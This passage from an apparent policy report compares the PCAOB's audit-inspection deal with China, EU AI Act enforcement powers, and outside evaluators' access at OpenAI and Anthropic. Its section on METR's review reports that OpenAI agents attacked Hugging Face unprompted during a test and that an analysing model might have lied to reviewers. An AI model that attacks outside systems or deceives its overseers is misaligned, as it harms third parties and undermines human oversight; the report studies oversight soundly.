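The threat was also credible. The Congressional Research Service estimated that about 200 Chinese companies, worth $1.3 trillion, traded on American exchanges. They made up only about 2.5 per cent of the American market, so a ban would have hurt American investors but done the exchanges little damage. The Chinese companies would have lost access to a market 2.6 times the size of those in China and Hong Kong combined. After the three years, the SEC would have had no discretion to spare them.

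Two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina, Sinopec and three other state-owned companies announced that they would delist from New York. They cited the cost of staying listed, but leaving also kept their future audit files away from American inspectors.

The PCAOB credits the act with changing China's position, though it has an interest in saying so because it used the act. The Congressional Research Service agrees that the act probably prompted the deal, and the timing is consistent with this. Negotiations without such a threat had failed for years, but Chinese officials began passing documents to American investigators in April 2022, four months after the first finding.

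### One agreement, two descriptions

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. Two further agreements cover inspections and investigations, according to the SEC's *Statement of Protocol*. The Americans did not publish the text, reportedly at China's request. The Congressional Research Service compared the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the protocol with the CSRC's statement and found that they differ in emphasis.

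| Issue | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing audits | The PCAOB decides alone | The two sides plan inspections through "thorough communications" |
| Getting documents | The PCAOB sees complete papers and keeps what it needs | Chinese authorities obtain the papers and hand them over |
| Interviews | The PCAOB has direct access to everyone involved in an audit | Chinese authorities take part |
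| Sensitive data | Inspectors see everything, some of it on a "view only" basis | The two sides must agree on how to use and protect it |

Most of these differences could be reconciled in practice. For example, a Chinese official could take papers to Hong Kong without removing any of them. But the Chinese version gave Beijing several opportunities to delay or influence an inspection, and the Congressional Research Service advised Congress to watch for this.

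### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong from September to November 2022 to inspect two firms, KPMG Huazhen from mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, according to its *FACT SHEET* of 15 December 2022. The inspectors first chose five audits, then added two in which the firms had assisted other auditors, one at each firm. They added an eighth after one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day.

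Neither firm learned of its selection until after the August agreement. The inspectors deliberately chose from the kinds of audits that China had withheld, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. The Congressional Research Service reported in September that the first batch included no state-owned companies managed by the central government. The PCAOB does not name the eight audited companies, so outsiders cannot tell how sensitive the hardest cases were.

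The inspectors read thousands of pages and conducted every interview they asked for. To test whether Chinese officials would let documents leave, they requested one batch halfway through the fieldwork and another at the end, and both arrived on time. Separately, PCAOB investigators looking into possible violations gave the CSRC a list of witnesses four days before the agreement and finished questioning them on 11 November, as planned.

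On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had complete access and withdrew its 2021 findings. Winston & Strawn's *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China-Based Companies* quotes the PCAOB's legal reasoning that it had to withdraw them because it had no evidence of current obstruction. The PCAOB was not predicting that China would keep cooperating, and it said it could reconsider at any time if China obstructed it. Later that month Congress cut the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

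The results suggest that the access was real. Nicodemus reports in Compliance Week that the PCAOB found "unacceptable rates" of deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. If a firm or the government had cleaned up the files beforehand, the inspectors would presumably have found fewer problems. But the results don't show that Chinese auditors are unusually bad, because the PCAOB had found similar numbers and types of problems in its first inspections elsewhere.

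### How the inspectors handled sensitive papers

The PCAOB said Chinese officials did not redact anything. The "view only" procedure let inspectors read sensitive material in full, presumably without taking copies. Inspectors at British chemical plants work under a similar rule.

The PCAOB could keep the papers it needed to support its findings. It could also give information to the SEC, as Mayer Brown's *PCAOB Secures Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Audit Firms* (2022) explains. A Chinese company therefore had to trust both the inspectors and the SEC, which could take it to court.

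The PCAOB publishes its inspection reports but at first withholds criticism of a firm's quality controls. The firm gets a year to correct the weaknesses, and the PCAOB publishes the criticism only if the firm fails to do so. American law also forbids the PCAOB to give details of particular investigations.

None of this shows that the papers stayed safe, and the PCAOB has had at least one serious leak in the United States. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG's American firm obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB employees it had hired and from current ones. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over the leak and over cheating in training exams. The leak helped KPMG prepare for inspections and did not involve a client's trade secrets, but inspectors did take confidential information to a new employer.

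### What has happened since

The access led to some penalties. In July 2025 the PCAOB permanently barred Centurion ZD, a Hong Kong audit firm, and fined it and its only partner $75,000 over audits of three companies. One was Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain that had fabricated sales, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

That was also the last day of the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, and enforcement then slowed sharply. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 audit cases completed in 2025 before she left and five in the rest of the year. The figures are worldwide, so they do not show that China became less cooperative. In January 2026 the SEC approved a 9.4 per cent cut in the PCAOB's budget, to $362.1 million (announcement reproduced in Newsfile's *SEC Approves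 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee*, 2026). Eight days later the SEC appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members.

American officials had doubts about the agreement by then. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators in February that the new board would examine whether Chinese companies' auditors were competent and whether access to them was "robust". *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) describes suspicions that China might be gaming the agreement. Nobody has publicly documented a new refusal like those before 2022.

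In October Logothetis became the first head of the PCAOB to visit mainland China. He watched his inspectors work in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a deputy finance minister in Beijing, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). In 2022 the inspectors had to work from Hong Kong, so their presence in Shanghai suggests China had relaxed one of its original conditions. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) presents the trip as part of an effort to sustain the agreement.

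The PCAOB may soon ask for fewer papers. *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* (Vien) reports that Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual files and more on firms' systems of quality control. This would cause fewer disputes with Chinese officials but make it harder to notice if they had started to withhold papers. In November the PCAOB created an enforcement unit for international cases. The same month, three accountants from Southeast Asia sued the board for ordering them to fly to Washington at their own expense, which they say goes beyond its powers (Perera 2026, *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped Authority*).

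China has meanwhile strengthened its domestic enforcement with new rules, in force since 1 October 2026, that consolidate the police's powers to inspect firms' compliance with the Data Security Law and related laws (Hunton, *China Issues New Rules on Cyberspace Security Inspection*, 2026). The rules could make it riskier for a firm to send data abroad without approval.

### Could governments threaten AI developers in the same way?

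The delisting threat would work on only some AI developers. Alibaba and Baidu build AI models and were both on the SEC's list in 2022, but DeepSeek is privately owned and has no American listing to lose. A company can also raise money in Hong Kong or from private investors. The existing act concerns access to auditors, so Congress would have to pass a new law to demand training records.

Chips are a more promising source of leverage. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on data centres abroad that rent computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other places. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, explains that suppliers may need a licence to sell advanced chips to such a data centre if it provides these companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 H100s, at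 about 15,800 units each, which is far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

The rule already makes disclosure a condition of getting chips. The data centre must identify its customers and whoever ultimately controls them, and if it refuses, the authorities may presume that the supplier knew about a forbidden use. Washington could in principle make licences depend on inspections of training runs too. But it already withholds many advanced chips from China, so it can't use the threat of cutting them off. It would have to offer more chips in return for inspections, and politicians who want to keep China behind would be hard to persuade. China could also decide to rely on its own chips, just as the state-owned companies decided to do without New York listings.

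China has no comparable leverage over American developers, because they sell little there. Settling the audit dispute did not require any, because the United States wanted to inspect Chinese firms and China mainly wanted to keep its companies listed. An AI agreement, however, would probably need inspections in both countries. The European Union could put pressure on both countries' developers by denying them access to its consumers.

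### Audit papers and model weights

China also had less to lose from inspection than an AI developer would. An audit file describes a company's past business, so a competitor who read it might learn a supplier's prices or the size of a contract. A competitor who stole an AI developer's model weights could run the model itself.

"View only" access would protect AI secrets less well than financial records. An inspector will forget most of a long list of bank balances, but an engineer may remember a new training method after reading it once. Reading the model weights is useless, so an inspector would have to run them on a machine that both sides trust.

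Sampling would also be less reliable for monitoring AI development than for inspecting audits. The eight audits inspected were equal to about 4 per cent of the number of companies in the PCAOB's 2021 count, but inspectors could learn a lot from them about how two accounting firms worked, because a careless firm is likely to make mistakes in more than one audit. A developer that broke an AI agreement might do so in only one training run and would have a strong incentive to follow the rules in the others.

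The role of the auditors may be easier to copy. The PCAOB checks the work of the accounting firms that audit Chinese companies instead of auditing the companies itself, so it can leave most of a company's records where they are. An AI agreement could likewise have firms in each country examine the developers there and let foreign inspectors read the examiners' files. Those files would have to contain enough evidence to convince a rival government, without including any code or weights. Accountants have detailed standards for what belongs in a working paper, and governments would first have to agree on equivalent standards for a training run.

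## The European Union's powers over foreign AI developers

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, but they want European customers, and the European Union has made disclosure a condition of selling in its market. The United States used access to its stock exchanges similarly when it threatened to delist Chinese companies. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company does this when it first supplies the model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge, according to the definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the act. In the earlier four-state example, the EU would be state D, where the company sells its finished model.

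Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models, which the act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also address dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, secure the model and the machines it runs on, and report serious incidents. The 2024 text presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations.

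### From a letter to a fine

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on models, and it does so through its AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that the act requires and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and the provider must answer.

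The AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92 if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can demand access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the model questions, or by other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it.

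The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request, misleads officials or refuses them access. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The developer can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, but the court may also increase it.

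Developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching them. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

### What officials may ask to see

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, specifies that "access" can include source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state during a test. Officials may ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and the regulation does not limit them to that.

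The EU has claimed the right to ask AI developers for their most valuable secrets, whereas nuclear and chemical inspectors try to avoid such secrets at the facilities they inspect. Developers also have no equivalent of managed access, because they must not impose technical limits that materially impede an evaluation. Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's purpose, and the Commission must specify in its decision the components to be accessed and the conditions, but the Commission makes the initial judgement about what is appropriate.

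The Commission can require a developer to switch off logs of what officials do with the model if this is necessary to protect the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation. This is probably because a developer who saw the test questions could train the model to pass. But if something later leaked, the developer might have no record of what officials had opened.

### Who else may read it

The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the act cover everything that providers of systemic-risk models hand over under Article 55, including trade secrets. The AI Office holds this material. It must consult the Board before an evaluation, but Article 92 does not entitle the Board to the developer's files.

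Outside experts can also see a developer's secrets, because the Commission may appoint them to carry out evaluations. It can choose them from a scientific panel, which has 60 independent members according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Before appointing an expert, the Commission checks for shared ownership, staff or management with AI companies, and for contracts with them going back at least 12 months. It also assesses the expert's information security. The developer may object to an expert who lacks independence or the required expertise.

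Experts must keep what they learn confidential and comply with Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty, which forbids officials to disclose professional secrets even after they leave. But the experts must stay independent only during their appointment. As with chemical weapons inspectors, nothing in the regulation stops a former evaluator from taking a job with a rival developer.

Company secrets could also reach competitors when the Commission is preparing a fine. The accused company can ask for the Commission's file as part of its right to defend itself, and that file may contain documents from other companies. The company's own staff see versions with the secrets blacked out. A few outside lawyers and technical experts, whom the company must name in advance, can normally read the full documents electronically or at the Commission's premises. They are not allowed to tell the company what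 they read.

If one of these advisers takes a job with the accused company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, both the adviser and the accused company must tell the Commission. The adviser must also confirm that he or she no longer has the documents and will keep their contents secret. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers, if the needs of the defence would not justify the harm from disclosure.

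A developer's best chance to protect a secret comes before disclosure. In proceedings over a fine, the Commission can set a deadline for the developer to mark its secrets, and may treat anything left unmarked as non-confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim of secrecy, the developer has a week to object. The Commission must then give reasons and wait at least another week before disclosing the information, which gives the developer some time to ask a court to intervene.

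If an expert fails to protect a developer's secrets, the Commission can dismiss the expert, but the regulation does not provide for compensation. The developer could sue the EU for damages under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It would have to prove that the EU seriously breached the law, that it suffered a loss, and that the breach caused the loss, which could be difficult without access logs. A chemical firm has less recourse if OPCW staff leak its secrets, because the OPCW is exempt from liability for their breaches.

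### The requests of August 2026

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), describes the supervision before then as very cooperative.

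The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient into thinking that answering was optional. Under the act's separate rules for AI systems, the products that companies build on models, a company may decline to answer a simple request, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Article 91, which covers models, does not provide for voluntary requests.

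Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that she confirmed the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives a similar total, more than 30 companies. Mondaq counts more than 30 in the copyright group alone and says they had neither published a detailed training summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

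The safety letters asked about security, independent outside evaluations and how developers monitor a model after release. They came with guidance on how outside evaluations should work because, Virkkunen said, advanced models are increasingly hard to assess. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently admitted that their software had made unplanned attacks on other companies during tests. The requests came only a few weeks after these incidents, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

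One regulator has therefore asked leading developers from rival countries about safety under a single law, without a treaty between those countries. But the Commission would have to evaluate a developer's model to check its written reply. In September Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mondaq expects evaluations to follow but mentions no refusals or fines.

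A large fine on an American company would also create a dispute with the US government. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports an argument by Anton Leicht, a critic of the EU's approach, that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. He thinks the US government regards sovereignty over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative. Help Net Security likewise expected the new powers to add to existing tension between the Commission and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The information requests are a weak test of Leicht's argument, since answering a letter is much less of a burden on a company than paying a fine or withdrawing a model.

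### Objections to the paperwork

Developers can comply by following the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments published in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI, which has challenged California's training-data law in court, signed only the safety and security chapter.

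The Commission answers that developers must comply but may choose how. Under Article 55, a provider of a systemic-risk model that neither follows an approved code nor meets a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Virkkunen argues that the act gives innovators legal certainty. She also thinks competition is now so intense that companies may release products without enough testing. She said that some of their warnings about AI could be marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

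Amendments to the EU's AI Act in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. They did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

The secrecy objection applies more strongly to Article 92, which may give outsiders access to model weights, than to the published summaries. The Commission has responded mainly with confidentiality duties in its July regulation, but no published evaluation has yet tested how well they work.

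### Development before release

The act's main weakness for monitoring frontier development is that most of that development happens before the act applies. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer in California could train a model and use it for a year to write code and help design its successor, without having to give the Commission any documentation on the model, as long as the developer never supplied it in the EU. The act covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, which might cover some internal uses, but that provision does not extend to models.

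The Code of Practice covers more of this period. Its safety chapter commits signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at set points during development, and to send the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release. The Commission therefore learns about parts of a training run, but mostly afterwards, and only if the developer plans to sell the model in Europe. A treaty that limited training runs would need a way to detect a forbidden run while it was under way.

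The July regulation contains one power that could apply earlier. In urgent cases, the Commission may prevent a company from making a model available if it makes a preliminary finding that the company has infringed the act. It is unclear how this would work for a model that had never been on the market. The developer could argue that it had not yet infringed the act, because the act exempts testing before release.

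The act does not apply to AI systems that governments or anyone else use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, although rival governments would probably worry about those systems most.

### Companies and servers outside Europe

A developer that dislikes the rules can leave the European market, but it would remain liable for past conduct. The Commission has five years to impose a fine and can restart that period by taking formal steps, normally up to a maximum of ten years. However, it would have no power over the developer's new models, and it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets.

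Most developers have a cheaper option. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply full documentation only in Europe, because paperwork costs little compared with building the model. They also cite a counterargument that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so maintaining a separate version for Europe would be expensive. This disagreement matters a lot for raising safety standards worldwide but less for monitoring, because documentation written for Europe would still describe the model used elsewhere.

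Servers abroad are a more serious problem because the Commission can demand remote access to weights stored in Virginia but cannot send officials into the building without American consent. Mondaq describes inspections of premises only for certain AI systems, not for models as such. Officials testing a model remotely may therefore be unable to confirm that it is the version customers use. They also cannot independently count the chips that trained it, which is the bottom step on the earlier ladder of demands, even though the EU can order the developer to disclose the most sensitive material at the top.

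The blocking statute in China's Data Security Law could also make it hard for a Chinese developer to comply with a Commission request for its records. If Beijing decided that the Commission counted as a foreign law-enforcement body, the developer would face conflicting legal demands, as the Chinese audit firms did, and the Commission might need its own agreement with Beijing.

<!-- Note for the editor: the wording of Article 78 itself is deliberately not used here, because the researcher's note leaves that decision to you. The confidentiality passage relies on Regulation 2026/1755, Article 55(3) and the EU treaty instead. -->

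## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic let outside researchers work in their offices and read internal records. No law required this, and the European Commission cannot enter those offices. Most of the researchers came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that tests frontier models.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. During the test, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*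 (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The reviewers had copies of those messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did, including the agents' unedited reasoning. The secrecy objection applies strongly to reasoning traces like these. The reviewers also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

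OpenAI limited the review to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The reviewers did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs worked. The technology site The Decoder lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, and METR did not get all of it.

| What METR says investigators need | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
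| The ability to run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said that it had shut the internal model down after the attack and that its own researchers could not use it either.

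Reviewers who depend on a company for records need a way to detect missing ones. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts that it had selected itself. After METR pointed out the limitations, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This is a good check, although both sets of records came from OpenAI.

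The reviewers also had more material than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. At 2 million tokens each and three-quarters of a word per token, 1,300 transcripts would contain about 2 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to finish them. The reviewers therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had lied to them. METR took no payment for the review, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

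### What OpenAI withheld

METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI withheld details of how it had trained and used the internal model, along with some figures about the transcripts. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed part of a name that one agent had chosen for itself. It cited intellectual property, and a competitor might learn something from these details. For example, the length of a transcript may show how long a model can keep working on one task.

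METR says that, apart from any removals the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but they know more than they would if OpenAI had edited the report without disclosing it.

METR also needs good relations with developers, and its staff knew that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents. They admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

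### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that every frontier developer admit a permanent team of outside "embedded evaluators" with ongoing access much like an employee's. METR, by contrast, arrived at OpenAI after harm had already occurred. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, embedded evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. The EU's AI Act exempts most of the training period.

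Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) took this as proof that a long report can be incomplete.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Nolan (2026) calls the access permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, but a company that grants access voluntarily can presumably withdraw it. In November, Amodei (2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A law requiring them would remove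 that choice.

The details were harder to settle than the principle. In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. METR responded by publicly proposing private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR's team had started. Six METR employees have office space, company computers, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic does not let them see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture (their internal design). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains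 that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand, and METR can object publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

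Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The company still chooses them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect, since a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

Six people is also a small team. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents, though he would still rather have them there than not. His objection would be decisive if their job were to make sure that a company with thousands of employees had hidden nothing. It matters less if they mainly follow up on particular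 risks and staff talk to them openly, as Anthropic encourages.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Unfinished research is at the top of the ladder of demands described earlier, so this was a good subject for reviewers with deep access.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas the right it had announced three weeks earlier covered only narrow categories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it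 could and could not discuss, although it found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing the secret.

According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion, but nobody outside them can check. An American reader who trusts METR still learns a good deal from the assessment, but a Chinese official has much less reason to trust METR and cannot see the evidence that might have persuaded him.

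### The price of each safeguard

Redaction makes evaluators less useful to the public, and the other ways of protecting secrets also have drawbacks. METR's team at Anthropic has signed binding agreements and works in isolation, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This should stop secrets from spreading through METR to other developers, but it also keeps the colleagues best able to spot a mistake from looking at the evidence.

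Companies or governments could also require evaluators to hold a security clearance. The background check might catch a spy, and it would reassure officials who regard model weights as a national asset. But the requirement would also let the government decide who may evaluate a company, and an administration friendly with the company could keep out a critic. In the United States, normally only citizens can get a full clearance, so the requirement would exclude nearly all foreign evaluators.

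Former chemical weapons inspectors and EU experts may move to a competitor of a company they inspected. Limits on later employment would stop AI evaluators from doing the same, but evaluators are likely to resist them. Few people can judge a frontier training run, and the best-paid jobs for them are at the developers. A two-year ban on working for any developer would probably drive many of them away. A ban that covered only competitors would be worse for independence, because the company under review would be the only developer that could hire the evaluator. Barring evaluators from joining the company they reviewed would protect their independence best, but it wouldn't stop them from taking the company's secrets to a competitor.

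### The White House accord and the Illinois law

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after Amodei's first essay and before METR's arrival at Anthropic. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check the monitoring, and to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of each company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

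*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a testing method. One company's audit may therefore be far more demanding than another's. Under the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four commitments involves showing the results to the public or a government. The signatories do accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

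Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. According to The Decoder, the bill was one of several state transparency bills that Anthropic backed. Large developers will no longer be able to avoid an audit when they expect bad news. For international monitoring, however, a compulsory audit is useful only if its results reach people outside the company in enough detail to be convincing. Other governments would learn nothing from a full report that went only to the board, and a public summary would face the same pressure for redactions as METR's assessment.

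### Evaluators from abroad

American developers already work with some foreign organizations. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has evaluated unreleased American models since 2024, mostly by testing them rather than by reading company files. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, a firm founded in London and now owned by Accenture, though Anthropic's partnerships with organizations other than METR are at an early stage and more limited.

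Companies would find an evaluator from an international body harder to accept, because the body would probably answer to China among other members. An American developer seems very unlikely to voluntarily give a Chinese institute the access that METR has. Anthropic will not routinely show its architecture even to the nonprofit it picked, and Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft and continued export controls on China.

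Even a company willing to admit outside evaluators would have to deal with American export law. Under the Export Administration Regulations, letting a foreign citizen inspect controlled technology or source code counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if the inspection takes place in the United States. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or to information that the company has published. Whether an evaluator needs a licence therefore depends on their nationality and what they will see. In January 2025 the American government issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule.

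A Chinese institute might also be on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that usually cannot receive any American technology covered by export regulations without a licence. In March 2025 the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute. Foreign evaluation remains possible because the US government can license the access it restricts, but an American developer could not admit a Chinese evaluator to its most sensitive work on its own authority. A Chinese developer that wanted to admit Americans might also need Beijing's approval under the Data Security Law.

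### Whether willing companies disprove the secrecy objection

Supporters of inspection can now point out that two leading developers have shown outsiders some of their most sensitive records. After an embarrassing incident, OpenAI handed over more than a thousand transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact, which it would not have done if every outside reader were an unacceptable danger. These disclosures make it hard to maintain the strongest version of the objection, that no outsider can safely see anything important.

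Most companies that resist inspection could accept a weaker form of it without much discomfort. OpenAI and Anthropic chose reviewers they knew, decided what to keep from them, could remove secrets from what the reviewers published, and could decline to repeat the exercise. An international inspectorate would give them none of this control. Britain can refuse an individual chemical weapons inspector, but the inspectors work for the OPCW, and a factory owner who dislikes them cannot hire a different organisation.

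A developer that wanted to show it could accept real inspection might let someone else choose the reviewer. For example, it could accept anyone from a list drawn up by several governments, and let a second expert from the list read the unredacted evidence and say publicly whether it supported the first reviewer's conclusions. The second expert could do this without revealing any secrets, though the company would have to trust one more person it had not picked. The company's response to such a request would be better evidence about the secrecy objection than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has done so far.

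## Checking a training run without seeing its code, data or model

METR's reviewers could check OpenAI's account of the July attack only by reading OpenAI's records. Under several technical proposals, machines would check a developer's records and report to inspectors only whether they were accurate. A rival government could then check a training run without its inspectors seeing the code, data or weights.

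The proposals use different hardware but mostly follow the same procedure. During the run, the developer gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of its records, and chips or sensors log what the hardware does. The inspectors later choose parts of the run at random. A trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have vetted and secured, repeats those parts and reports whether the results match. Rival states have not yet tried the whole procedure, and no treaty requires it.

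### Committing to a record

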